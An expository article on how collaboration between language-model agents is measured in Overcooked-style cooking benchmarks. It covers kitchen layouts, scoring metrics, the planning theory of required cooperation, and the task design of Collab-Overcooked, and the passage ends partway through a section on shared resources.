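# Measuring collaboration between two language-model agents in a cooking task

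## The two-agent cooking task

Overcooked-AI is a simulated kitchen in which two players cook and deliver soup for a shared score. Researchers use it to test whether AI agents can work together. Since 2023, some of those agents have been language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a description of the situation and chooses the next action or message. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the kitchen as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked* and described it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They wanted a game that was hard to coordinate in but easy enough for learning algorithms to play.

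Their argument for using a cooperative game starts with competitive ones. An agent that trains against copies of itself can beat human experts at Go, and a human opponent's mistakes only improve its position. When the score is shared, a partner's mistake lowers it for both players. In their worked example, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 points on the assumption that the human will then pick the best continuation. The human picks the other one, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result. Skill at competitive games is therefore weak evidence of skill at working with a partner, which needs its own test.

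### One soup, step by step

At each time step, both players choose one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay, or "interact", whose effect depends on the object directly in front of the player. A player can hold one object at a time. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. To make soup, the players put three onions into a pot, where they cook for 20 steps. A player then scoops the soup into a dish and carries it to the serving point, which earns 20 points. Both players get the same reward, regardless of who did the work.

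CoGrid, a re-implementation of the game, draws one of the standard kitchens, Cramped Room, like this:

```
CCUCC
O   O
C   C
C=C@C
```

C is a counter, O an onion dispenser, U the pot, = the dishes and @ the serving point. The six blank squares are floor.

A cook starts on the upper right floor square, facing the onion dispenser. "Interact" picks up an onion, and "left" moves the cook one square over, to the spot below the pot. "Up" turns the cook to face the pot but doesn't move them, because the pot is in the way. "Interact" then drops the onion in. That makes four actions. Each of the next two onions takes five, since the cook has to step back to the dispenser first. After 14 steps the pot is full and the soup starts to cook. Fetching a dish from the bottom wall and returning to the pot takes six steps, and the cook then waits another 14 for the soup to finish. One more "interact" puts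 the soup in the dish, and getting it to the serving point takes four more actions. The total is 39 steps.

A second cook can save some of those steps by having the dish ready or by putting onions on a counter for the next pot. A hand-off occurs when one player puts an object down and the other picks it up and uses it. But neither player can shorten the cooking time, and only one floor square faces the pot. Two players cannot stand on the same square, according to the player instructions in *CooT* (2025), so a helper in this room can easily get in the way.

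Details vary between versions. HumanCompatibleAI's packaged release, *Overcooked-AI*, allows up to three ingredients in a pot, and some researchers use tomatoes. In the version that *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes to its agents, a player must also press "interact" with empty hands to start the cooking. Small changes like these affect scores, which is one reason to be careful when comparing numbers across papers.

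### The five layouts

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchen layouts that researchers still use. Cramped Room, shown above, has one pot, one serving point and so little floor space that the players keep colliding. Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a separate side with everything needed to make soup, but the distances differ. According to *MARS-RA* (2026), the player on the left has a long walk to the onions and a short one to the serving point, while the player on the right has the reverse. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which players going in opposite directions block each other. Forced Coordination puts one player on each side of a counter, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving point on the other. Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a central counter, where a player can carry onions the long way round or pass them across the counter.

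Two of these layouts keep the players apart, but only Forced Coordination makes them depend on each other. In the version of Forced Coordination in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), which uses tomatoes instead of onions, the left-hand player can only pass ingredients and dishes over the counter, and the right-hand player can cook and deliver only what the left-hand player passes. In the other four layouts, one player could fill every order alone, given enough time.

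### How a language model plays

A language model works on text, so a program first has to describe the kitchen in words. An early example is ProAgent, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested on all five layouts. Their program lists the coordinates of the pot, the dispensers and the serving point, then adds a line on the current state, such as that each player holds an onion and the pot is empty. The model writes a short analysis, predicts its partner's next action, and picks one high-level action of its own, such as filling a dish with soup. The paper calls these actions skills.

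Ordinary code handles much of the remaining work. If the chosen skill is impossible at that moment, the system has the model go through the skill's preconditions, find the one that fails and choose again. Once a skill passes, a path-search program breaks it into single moves, going around the partner if necessary. The system also stores recent states and the model's predictions of the partner's actions. When a prediction is wrong, the system overwrites or flags it, and the model reads the correction before its next decision.

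Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. In Cramped Room, the full system scored 204. It scored 184 without the guess about the partner, and 100 without either the guess or the written analysis. These are single figures with no spread, so the 20-point gap is weak evidence, but at face value the guess added one soup and the written analysis added about four. Removing the check on impossible skills did more damage, cutting the success rate to 20%. Much of what looks like teamwork in such a score is therefore competent error handling.

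Some recent systems drop the path-search program and let the model choose every step. Sivakumaran and colleagues give the model a text map of the kitchen and ask for one of the six basic actions each turn. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 90 points in Cramped Room with a copy of itself as partner, less than half of what ProAgent scored there, also over 400 steps. The models, partners and rules all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, a model that must navigate as well as plan can fail to deliver a soup for more reasons, and a low score does not show whether the pair failed to cooperate or just walked into counters.

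### What the scores count

Success rate is the share of runs in which the team finishes its assigned dish before time runs out. It suits tests built around single orders, such as those designed for language models in *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Reward, the older measure, is the total number of points a pair earns over a fixed period, usually 400 steps. Each soup is worth 20 points, so ten soups give a reward of 200. Carroll and colleagues used reward as "a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that a pair cannot score highly in this kitchen without coordinating well.

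Throughput is the number of dishes delivered per episode. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it with 50-step episodes because success rates no longer distinguished between teams in its shared kitchen. On the easiest level, one prompting method produced 4.9 dishes per episode and another produced 6.5, but both would have had success rates at or near 100%.

A score also depends on who the partner is. The easiest partner to find is a copy of the agent, and testing with a copy is called self-play. The term also refers to training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues showed that self-play scores can overstate how well an agent works with others. Their agents, trained in self-play, did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play, because the copies had settled on habits that other partners didn't share.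 In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. When paired with a person who had started filling the bottom pot, such an agent stood waiting for a soup from the top pot that never came.

The depth of that failure is open to dispute. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of it to situations the agents had never met in training, so they lacked experience more than coordination skill. Two copies of a language model have no private habits from training together in the kitchen, but they tend to reason alike. In an example from Sivakumaran and colleagues' paper, two copies of Qwen3-8B both decide at the same moment to fetch a dish.

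### Two runs with the same score

All of these measures count finished dishes, so they don't measure how much each agent contributed. For example, two teams in Counter Circuit could each deliver three soups in 400 steps and score 60. In one team, a cook puts onions on the central counter, and the partner picks them up on the other side and cooks them. In the other, one cook carries every onion around the loop while the partner stands in a corner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Who is Helping Whom?* and warn that a capable human can make up for an idle AI partner in this way, so the team still earns a high reward.

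Three soups is a realistic number for someone working alone. When Carroll and colleagues collected games between pairs of people, they discarded those that scored below roughly what one person could manage without help. For Counter Circuit, the cutoff was 180 points in about 1,200 steps, or three soups per 400 steps.

A program that never hesitates can do much better than a person, and its best solo score in Cramped Room can be worked out from the floor plan. After the first soup, a lone cook needs 41 steps between deliveries: 16 to refill the pot, 20 for cooking and five to dish up and serve. That allows nine soups in 400 steps, or 180 points, if the idle partner stays out of the way in the upper left corner. Zhang and colleagues paired ProAgent and five kinds of trained agent with one another in that room, and the average scores ran from 164 to 197. A flawless cook with an idle partner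 would therefore have scored near the middle of that range.

In Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone, the same agents averaged between 7 and 62 points, or about three soups at best. The layouts also differ in other ways, so the drop does not measure cooperation alone. Still, it shows that a good average in a kitchen one player could run alone is weak evidence of how agents will perform when each needs the other.

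Most agents that have played this game did not use language. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout by trial and error. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) continues that line of work and still reports its results on the original five layouts. ProAgent needed only a prompt and no training, but it sent no messages and inferred its partner's plans from the partner's actions. Asking a model before every action is also slow. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) cut the delay by 97% in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* by having the model write its decision rules in advance. Sun and colleagues instead let their two agents talk to each other. The agents make requests in plain language, and a researcher can check each request against what the partner does next.

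## When a task needs two agents and when it only allows them

Forced Coordination is the only one of the five layouts in which neither cook can make soup alone. Planning theory, the branch of AI concerned with finding actions that lead to a goal, has an exact way to state this difference. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) set it out for teams of agents in general in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, and Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016) revised the analysis under the same title.

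This distinction has a precedent from 2007 in research on planning programs for actions that take time and can overlap. *When is Temporal Planning Really Temporal?*, by Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues, separated problems where overlap only makes the plan shorter from problems where every solution has overlapping actions. The programs that won the field's main competition in 2002, 2004 and 2006 could fail to find any solution to the second kind. They still won because the competition didn't include such problems, as Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues found in *Evaluating Temporal Planning Domains* after going through its problem sets and repairing some modelling errors. They concluded that some of the field's apparent progress might be illusory. Apparent progress in collaboration might be illusory too if it is measured in a cooking task that never requires two agents.

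### Facts, actions, a start and a goal

A planning problem consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a starting situation and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, write the result of performing action *a* in situation *S* as

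S′ = (S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action changes a situation by removing the facts it makes false and adding the ones it makes true. A plan is a series of actions that leads from the starting situation to one in which the goal holds.

Biswas and colleagues describe Overcooked using facts such as "the counter is empty" and "the soup is served". The preconditions for putting an onion on a counter are that the cook is holding an onion and the counter is empty. Afterwards, the onion is on the counter and the cook's hands are empty, so both preconditions are false. An onion being on the counter is a precondition for picking it up, so the effect of one cook's action can be a precondition for the other's.

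In a multi-agent problem, each agent has its own set of actions. Zhang and Kambhampati call a problem *k-agent solvable* if some group of *k* agents from the team can reach the goal using only their own actions. A problem has required cooperation if the team can solve it but no single agent can, so every plan that solves it contains actions by at least two agents. If any agent can solve the problem alone, cooperation is optional, which Biswas and colleagues call "non-required cooperation".

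The definition applies to a whole problem, including its start and goal, so the floor plan alone doesn't determine whether a task needs two agents. Suppose a game of Forced Coordination began with a cooked soup in the pot and a clean dish on the shared counter. The right-hand cook could deliver that soup alone, but the next soup would need both cooks.

### Agents who differ and agents who are alike

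Zhang and Kambhampati looked for the causes of required cooperation in a simplified setting, where actions are instantaneous and happen one after another, and agents affect each other only through shared facts, such as what is on the counter. They also excluded goals about the agents themselves, because a goal like "both cooks are at the door" trivially requires two agents.

The most obvious reason a task needs two agents is that the agents differ, which can happen in three ways. One may be unable to reach states the other can, as when one truck can't enter part of a city. One may have a property the other lacks, such as a camera. Or one may be able to perform actions the other can't, as a plane can fly and a truck can't. But a difference makes both agents necessary only if the task depends on it. A truck can deliver a parcel across town without a plane. In the cooking experiment in *Partner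 Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), some partners can't pick up vegetables and others can't cut or deliver. These limits make the partner less useful, but they don't make it necessary, because the main agent has every ability.

If a task needs several agents only because the agents differ, a single imaginary agent with everyone's abilities could do it, provided the real agents can meet to pass things on. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati used this to build a program that plans for the imaginary agent and then splits the plan among the real ones. It solved 98.6% of the problems from 11 of the 12 problem sets in a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners. They also write in their introduction that most of the competition's problem sets need several agents only for efficiency. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that one agent with everyone's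 abilities could solve nearly all the problems in those 11 sets. The real team may have no such agent, just as it has no flying truck that could deliver the parcel alone.

Identical agents can also need each other, for either of two reasons. First, some changes can't be undone. For example, a robot may have every ability a job requires but not enough battery to finish it. Second, a task can contain a circular dependency, which the papers illustrate with a burglary. A diamond has to get from room 1 to room 2, but taking it locks the door between the rooms, and the switch that unlocks the door is in room 2. A lone thief who takes the diamond is locked in room 1. With two thieves, one can wait by the switch and open the door for the other.

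Zhang and Kambhampati find such circles by drawing a graph of everything that can change. An arrow runs from one item to another if changing the second requires the first to be in a certain state. A plain line joins two items that a single action changes together. In the burglary, taking the diamond requires the thief to be in room 1 and changes the lock, so an arrow runs from the thief's location to the lock. Walking through the door requires it to be unlocked and changes the thief's location, so another arrow runs back.

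Their main theorem is that, when the agents are identical, only these two causes can make a problem need more than one. If the team can solve the problem, the graph has no such loops, and every item in it can move freely between its states whenever the items it depends on can, then any single agent can solve the problem alone. A graph without loops can be sorted into levels, so an agent can set the upper items however a lower one needs them, change the lower one, and then reset the upper ones without undoing that change. The converse is false, since a problem can contain a loop and still be solvable by one agent.

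How many agents are enough? Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati give an upper limit for identical agents, again on the condition that everything can move freely between its states. Every loop must also pass through some item of an agent's own state, such as its location, and only arrows, never plain lines, may connect those items to the rest of the graph. Finally, the agents must be free to choose where they start. The number needed is then at most

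∏ |D(v)|, taken over every *v* in CR

where CR contains the agent-state items in the loops and any others that arrows lead to from them, and |D(v)| is the number of values item *v* can take. The idea is to station one agent in every combination of states, so that nobody has to change state. The burglary has one such item, location, with two values, and the limit of two happens to be exact. In general it can be far too high. (The 2014 paper has the condition on loops the wrong way round, and the two papers also swap the labels "type-1" and "type-2", so the later version is the one to use.)

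The formula doesn't apply to Overcooked. A cook can hold only one object, so a description of the game has to record whether each cook's hands are empty. Picking up an onion changes both the cook's hands and the counter in one action, which adds an undirected edge to the game's graph, and the formula allows only directed edges.

There is no fast general test for required cooperation either. Zhang and Kambhampati proved that deciding it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Their proof takes any problem for one agent and adds a second agent, whose only action reaches the goal once the first agent has taken one easy step. The pair can always succeed, so cooperation is required exactly when the original problem had no solution. A fast test for required cooperation would therefore also be a fast test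 for whether a single agent has a plan, which is already PSPACE-complete to decide. This hardly matters for a small kitchen, where a researcher can remove one cook and use a search program to look for a solo plan.

### The definition in the kitchen

In Forced Coordination the search would fail for both cooks, since one can't reach the pot and the other can't reach the onions. In the theory's terms, the cooks differ in where they can stand, like the truck that can't enter part of the city. One could also describe them as identical cooks who start on opposite sides of a barrier, in which case the cause would be that they can't cross the whole map. Neither cook has a solo plan under either description.

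In Counter Circuit the search would succeed, because one cook can carry every onion round the loop, so cooperation is optional. Torreño and colleagues describe a similar delivery problem in which one truck could take a parcel all the way, but in the best plan it passes the parcel to a second truck at a depot.

A designer can also require cooperation without a wall across the whole kitchen. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version of Overcooked with several recipes, each combining two ingredients, such as lettuce and onion. Each player can reach some of the ingredients, but no player can reach both ingredients for any recipe.

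### The dispute over CuisineWorld

*MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CuisineWorld, a text-based kitchen with 33 dishes and eight kinds of cooking tool. One language model acts as a dispatcher and gives every cook a command at every step. New orders keep arriving and expire if the team takes too long. The score is the share of orders completed, averaged over five arrival rates. With two cooks, GPT-4 completed 32% of orders on average at the fastest rate and 94% at the slowest.

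In a table comparing CuisineWorld with other benchmarks, Gong and colleagues say it has many tasks that "mandate teamwork". Sun and colleagues object that a single agent can complete many of them. They are right when there is one order and no time limit, because every cook can reach every location and use every tool. Tuna sashimi needs only chopped tuna, so one cook can fetch the fish, chop it and put it on the serving table. A pasta dish takes more tools, but the rules don't require a second cook for any step.

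Even if one cook can make each dish, they may be too slow to make all of them before the orders expire. Gong and colleagues report nearly the same scores for teams of two, three and four cooks (0.673, 0.694 and 0.692), but a score for one cook is what would settle the dispute. The closest available result is from a study with 12 people, who completed a larger share of orders with model-run helpers than alone. This shows that the helpers were useful, but not that any particular order needed them.

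### How a deadline changes the answer

Whether a task needs two agents can depend on its time limit. Suppose a dish has two parts, each of which takes one cook eight steps to prepare, and combining and serving them takes four more. Both cooks can reach everything. A lone cook needs 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 steps, while two cooks who prepare the parts at the same time need 8 + 4 = 12.

| Step limit | Solo plan, 20 steps | Joint plan, 12 steps | Cooperation |
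|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | fits with 5 to spare | fits with 13 to spare | optional |
| 15 | 5 too long | fits with 3 to spare | required |
| 12 | 8 too long | fits exactly | required, with no room for error |

The kitchen is the same in every row. Cooperation is required when the limit is 12 to 19 steps and optional when it is 20 or more. Below 12 steps the task is impossible, so the definition doesn't apply.

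The step limit also affects what a failure means. At 15 steps, a pair that fails has wasted more than three steps or never worked together. At 12, a single collision causes a failure, so a pair can cooperate sensibly and still score zero. At 25, a cook can wait five steps for a partner and still finish alone. If the limit were exactly 20, any waiting would rule out the solo plan, and a cautious cook would have a good reason not to try.

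The theorems don't cover deadlines. In Zhang and Kambhampati's model, actions happen one at a time, so the joint plan is as long as the solo plan, at 20 actions. Two cooks save time only if they can act in the same step, as they do in Overcooked. Zhang and Kambhampati note that adding time to the model can only make required cooperation more likely. Cushing and colleagues excluded deadlines from their definition of a problem set because almost every set would require overlapping actions if deadlines were allowed.

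Time limits are therefore part of a benchmark's design. Sun and colleagues set each task's limit by multiplying the best possible completion time by a fixed factor. In the invented kitchen, a factor of 1.25 gives a limit of 15 steps, so the cooks must cooperate, while a factor of 2 gives 24 steps, enough for one cook to do everything. If a kitchen keeps the cooks apart, as Sun and colleagues' does, they must cooperate whatever the factor.

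A deadline can also require two workers without requiring them to work together. Suppose an order calls for four of the invented dishes in 40 steps, in a kitchen with enough stations for both cooks. One cook can make only two dishes in that time, but two cooks can make two each without ever touching the same object. This counts as required cooperation because every plan has actions by both. Zhang and Kambhampati have a similar example with two trucks and two parcels on one-way roads. Each truck delivers one parcel and can't come back for the other, so the job needs both trucks even though they don't interact.

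Torreño and colleagues use the narrower term *group goal* for a single goal for which every plan includes actions by more than one agent. Neither parcel delivery is a group goal, since one truck can complete it. Delivering a soup in Forced Coordination is a group goal, because no soup can reach the serving point without a hand-off.

### Actions, knowledge and messages

Required cooperation means that one agent needs another's actions, not just its knowledge or messages. If one agent could carry out a plan alone, cooperation is optional, even if no one knows that plan. For example, a cook might be able to reach every station but have no recipe, while a partner has the recipe but can't leave the office. The cook needs the partner's knowledge, but cooperation is still optional because the cook could carry out every step alone.

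Sun and colleagues make two separate design choices in Collab-Overcooked. They give the agents different stations, so that each needs the other's actions, and they give the recipe to only one agent, so that the other needs its knowledge. They say that the agents must therefore communicate, but an agent without the recipe may be able to work out the next step from what its partner leaves on the counter. Messages are strictly necessary only when one agent knows something the other needs and cannot see or infer.

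Two agents can depend on each other completely without exchanging messages if both know the recipe and see the whole kitchen. In Forced Coordination, the left-hand cook sees an empty pot and puts an onion on the counter. The right-hand cook sees the onion and puts it in the pot. After three onions, the left-hand cook passes a dish across. Carroll and colleagues' trained agents played this layout without a way to send messages.

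The wall determines which jobs each cook can do, so the two don't have to divide the work themselves. Where cooperation is optional, the division of work is open, and talking may be more useful. *Partner Capability Estimation* reports that many joint plans in its version of Overcooked earn similar returns, so success depends partly on the agents having the same conventions. Two agents that know the recipe perfectly can still go for the same dish. Either a message or a fixed rule about who goes first would prevent that.

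A single model can control both cooks in a task that needs two. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish agents that make a plan from agents that carry it out, and their definition counts only the latter. *DuoCook* (2026) includes kitchens with mandatory hand-offs, but one model controls both cooks. It therefore tests whether a model can coordinate two cooks, not whether it can work with a partner whose intentions it has to guess.

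| Test | Partner's actions | Partner's knowledge | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination, recipe known to both | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Counter Circuit, recipe known to both | optional | not needed | not needed |
| Collab-Overcooked | needed | needed by one agent | needed, according to its designers |
| *DuoCook*, hand-off kitchens | needed | one model knows everything | no partner to write to |
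| Open kitchen of Yuan and colleagues | optional | not needed | not available |

The last row is a variant of Collab-Overcooked in which Yuan and colleagues removed all three needs. Both agents can reach every station and have the full recipe, and neither can address the other.

### What each kind of task can test

When a dish requires a hand-off, a finished dish proves that one took place. This makes success rates and rewards much easier to interpret, and Biswas and colleagues found that reward followed teamwork closely in Forced Coordination and only weakly in Counter Circuit. But a task that requires cooperation can't show whether an agent would choose to cooperate. The left-hand cook in Forced Coordination has nothing useful to do except pass things over the counter. An agent that looks for its partner's help whenever it would save time would look the same there as one that passes onions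 because it can do nothing else with them.

Success also does not show that the agents contributed equally to the planning. If they can exchange messages, one can work out the whole plan and tell the other what to do at each step. Both then help finish the dish, but only the first has shown that it can organise a joint task.

When cooperation is optional, as in Counter Circuit, a researcher can see whether a cook chooses to pass onions or carry them, and whether the partner picks up the onions it is offered. Even a cook that is willing to cooperate may carry them, because an onion carried to the pot counts whatever the partner does, while one left on the counter is useful only if the partner picks it up. Biswas and colleagues think the same asymmetry affects training. Agents that learn by trial and error seldom come across the cooperative strategy, so they often end up working separately.

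A cook that works alone in Counter Circuit may therefore be unable to cooperate, or may have judged correctly that its partner wouldn't respond. Changing the partner can help distinguish these explanations. If the cook still carries every onion itself when its new partner is programmed to take whatever is on the counter, distrust is no longer a good reason for working alone. To check this, the researcher has to record which cook moved each onion.

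## Dividing stations, ingredients and the recipe between two agents

A cook in Counter Circuit can pass an onion over the counter or walk around the counter with it. Sun and colleagues removed that choice in Collab-Overcooked. Their kitchen has two halves, and every dish needs stations from both. The two agents, Alice and Bob, can exchange items only over a counter that both can reach, and only Bob has the recipe.

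| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Own stations | ingredient dispenser, dish dispenser, chopping board, blender | pot, oven, delivery point |
| Shared station | counter | counter |
| Actions both have | pick up, put in utensil, place on counter, wait | pick up, put in utensil, place on counter, wait |
| Own actions | cut, stir | cook, bake, fill dish, deliver |
| Recipe | no | yes |

A utensil here is any station that changes food, and each one has its own list of the ingredients it accepts and what they become. A pumpkin becomes pumpkin slices on the chopping board, and the slices become baked slices in the oven. Researchers can edit these lists, along with almost everything else in the kitchen, in a single layout file.

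Alice can't heat or deliver anything, and Bob can't get an ingredient or a clean dish. Neither could serve even a boiled egg alone, so all 30 tasks in the benchmark require cooperation. Sun and colleagues compared their benchmark with seven others and marked only their own as fully forcing agents to collaborate. RocoBench, a set of six tasks for teams of robots, partly does so.

It also matters which agent has the recipe. An agent without it can sometimes infer the next step from what its partner leaves on the counter, but Alice has to supply the first ingredient before Bob has put anything anywhere. Alice can see the whole kitchen, but at the start the pot, the oven and Bob's hands are all empty, so nothing indicates that the dish needs pumpkin. Bob therefore has to tell Alice what is needed before Alice can pass it over. If Alice had the recipe instead, Bob would receive pumpkin slices,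 with an oven and a pot to choose from, and could make a fair guess without a message from Alice.

### Baked Pumpkin Soup, action by action

Bob's recipe for Baked Pumpkin Soup has one ingredient and four steps: cut a pumpkin into slices, bake the slices for three time steps, cook them in a pot for three more, then fill a dish with the soup and deliver it. For each task, Sun and colleagues wrote at least one reference trajectory, a list of each agent's correct actions in order. For this soup, Alice has seven actions and Bob has nine.

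The table below aligns the two lists so that each action comes as early as possible. Its rows show order, not time, because they omit walking and waiting for the oven and the pot.

| Row | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up a pumpkin from the dispenser | |
| 2 | puts it on the chopping board | |
| 3 | cuts it | |
| 4 | picks up the slices | |
| 5 | places the slices on the counter (hand-off 1 starts) | |
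| 6 | picks up a dish from the dispenser | picks up the slices from the counter (hand-off 1) |
| 7 | places the dish on the counter (hand-off 2 starts) | puts the slices in the oven |
| 8 | | bakes them |
| 9 | | picks up the baked slices |
| 10 | | puts them in the pot |
| 11 | | cooks them |
| 12 | | picks up the dish from the counter (hand-off 2) |
| 13 | | fills it with soup |
| 14 | | delivers it |

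If the slices never reach the counter, Bob has nothing to put in the oven or the pot. If the dish never reaches the counter, Bob can get as far as row 11, but the finished soup stays in the pot because he can't reach the dish dispenser. Both runs fail, although the second was three actions from the end.

The two hand-offs also differ in how much a delay matters. Bob can do nothing useful until the slices arrive, so every step Alice wastes in the first five rows delays the soup by a step. Alice can have the dish on the counter by row 7, but Bob doesn't need it until row 12, after the baking and the cooking, so being slow with the dish may not delay the soup.

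The recipe omits much of what the agents need for a plan. For the step "Cut a pumpkin into slices", Alice needs four actions to end up holding the slices and a fifth to pass them on. The recipe's four steps don't include the counter, and the last requires a dish without specifying where it comes from. Bob has to use both the recipe and the floor plan to work out what Alice should do, and express it as actions Alice can perform.

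One cook who could reach everything would need 12 actions to make the soup. The two agents need 16 between them because they also make two placements on the counter and two pick-ups from it. Bob's nine actions can't start until Alice has finished five, so the pair needs at least 14 actions in sequence. Not counting walking, dividing the work therefore makes this soup slower to produce.

### Counting what one agent does for the other

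Sun and colleagues sort their tasks into six levels by the minimum number of collaborative actions, actions one agent must perform for the other so that the dish can be finished. These actions make up four kinds of behaviour: getting an ingredient, processing it on Alice's side, getting a dish, and processing food on Bob's side. The table shows how many times each kind occurs at each level, and the last column gives their total of collaborative actions.

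| Level | Example | Ingredients | Processed by Alice | Dishes | Processed by Bob | Collaborative actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiled Egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Baked Pumpkin Slices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Baked Pumpkin Soup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | Sliced Pumpkin and Chickpea Stew | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | Mashed Potato and Pea Patty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | Potato Carrot and Onion Patty | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 17 |

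The seven actions at level 3 are the ones Alice takes to make the pumpkin soup. Bob's nine actions are left out because the total includes only actions by the agent who responds to requests.

The soup also explains most of the other totals. An ingredient costs Alice two actions, picking it up and placing it on the counter. Processing adds three: putting it in the utensil, cutting or stirring it, and picking up the result. A dish costs two. With *i* ingredients, *p* processing jobs for Alice and *d* dishes, the total is

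2*i* + 3*p* + 2*d*

The formula gives 6 + 9 + 2 = 17 for level 6, and it also gives the published totals for levels 1, 3, 4 and 5. It doesn't include Bob's processing, even though Sun and colleagues list that among the four kinds.

Level 2 is the exception, because the formula gives seven actions but the published total is five. No fixed number of actions per behaviour fits all six rows. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds one job for Bob and two actions, and going to level 4 adds one ingredient and two more actions. At two actions each, the one job and one ingredient in level 1 should take four actions, but the total is two. The simplest explanation is that the dish in the level 2 row is a mistake, since Alice needs exactly five actions to pass over one sliced ingredient without a dish.

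Sun and colleagues describe the number of collaborative actions as "increasing linearly with difficulty", which is only roughly true. A linear increase from 2 to 17 would add 3 actions at each level, but the actual increases are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The number rises by 5 between levels 5 and 6 but by only 2 between levels 3 and 4, so if a model's score falls more sharply between levels 5 and 6, the uneven increases could be part of the reason.

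The count is a fair measure of how much Alice has to do, but a weaker measure of how hard the two agents have to work to coordinate.

Most of Alice's actions prepare for hand-offs. The pumpkin soup, for example, has seven collaborative actions but only two hand-offs. If every ingredient crosses the counter separately, a level 6 dish has four hand-offs, one for each of its three ingredients and one for the dish. The number of hand-offs then doubles between levels 3 and 6, while the number of collaborative actions rises from seven to 17.

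The count also leaves out timing. The two actions that bring the dish count the same as the two that start and finish the work on the pumpkin, although a delay in one pair may have no effect and a delay in the other holds up everything. The count doesn't include Bob's waiting or the number of things Bob has to keep track of while the oven is on.

The total also doesn't measure how much the agents need to say, because Bob can ask for several actions in a single message. In one run that Sun and colleagues print, Bob asks Alice in one message to pick up a cauliflower, put it on the chopping board, cut it and place it on the counter. A pair that talks like this could finish a level 3 dish with one or two messages, while a more cautious pair might use seven.

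The count also leaves out the choice between plans. In a dish with two or three ingredients, the agents can often prepare them in any order, and someone has to pick one. Sun and colleagues allow for this by writing several reference trajectories for such dishes. They give the pumpkin soup just one because they say there is only one way to complete it, but Alice could also put the dish on the counter before touching the pumpkin. The soup would then arrive two actions later. The reference trajectory is therefore the fastest order but not the only one, which matters when researchers use it to score a run.

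### Thirty dishes and six workflows

Each level has five tasks, for 30 in all. Tasks in the same level share a workflow and differ only in their ingredients. Level 3 has pumpkin, bell pepper, carrot, mushroom and potato soups, and each involves cutting, baking, boiling and serving. Level 4 consists of stews with one sliced ingredient and one whole one, such as zucchini and chickpea. Level 5 consists of patties with two ingredients, and level 6 of patties with three.

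Sun and colleagues vary the ingredients so that a model's habits with a particular food don't distort its score. For instance, a model may have read many recipes in which potatoes are boiled and few in which they are baked and then boiled, and using five different vegetables averages out some of that effect. But the structure of the work stays the same across the five vegetables. Each model attempts every task ten times, so its score at one level comes from 50 attempts at essentially one problem. Those attempts give a good estimate of how the model does on that workflow, but much weaker evidence about other workflows with the same number of collaborative actions.

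This also limits the sense in which the tasks are "open-ended", as Sun and colleagues describe them in their abstract. The agents can say what they like, but every dish has a fixed recipe and few enough correct action sequences to write out by hand. Sun and colleagues chose such tasks so that they could check each action against a complete list of right answers. They acknowledge that in a more complicated environment the list could only be a sample, which would bias the scores towards the plans it included.

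### One and a half times the best possible time

The agents have 1.5 times the shortest possible time to finish each task, so a dish that takes at least 20 time steps has a limit of 30. Since neither agent can finish alone, this factor only determines how much time a pair can waste and still finish.

To choose the step limit, Sun and colleagues tested several values with GPT-4o and Llama3.1-70B, two models from 2024. GPT-4o failed most of the tasks with a factor of 1, which allows no wasted steps. They report that it completed most tasks up to level 4 with a factor of 1.5 or 2. In their main results, which use 1.5, its success rates were between 68% and 94% at levels 1 to 3 but only 34% at level 4, so the claim holds only for the first three levels.

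They settled on 1.5 because extra time did little for weaker models such as Llama3.1-70B on the harder tasks. Most of the models they tested had trouble above level 4 and often used up all the time available, so a longer limit mainly made failed runs more expensive. Sun and colleagues put the saving over a factor of 2 at about 33%. For a run that goes to the limit it is 25%, since 1.5 is three quarters of 2. (The 33% is the extra cost of going from 1.5 to 2.)

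A longer time limit should help a pair that is merely slow, but a pair that has lost track of the recipe will keep failing. The models gained little from more time, which suggests that slowness was not their main problem. The right limit, as a multiple of the optimum, depends on the models, and a pair that finishes nearly every dish within 1.5 times the optimum needs a tighter one.

### Passing goods and sharing a station

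Two agents can depend on a shared resource in two ways. In an exchange, one agent produces something and leaves it where the other can get it, as Alice does with the pumpkin slices. In a competition, both agents need a station that only one can use at a time.

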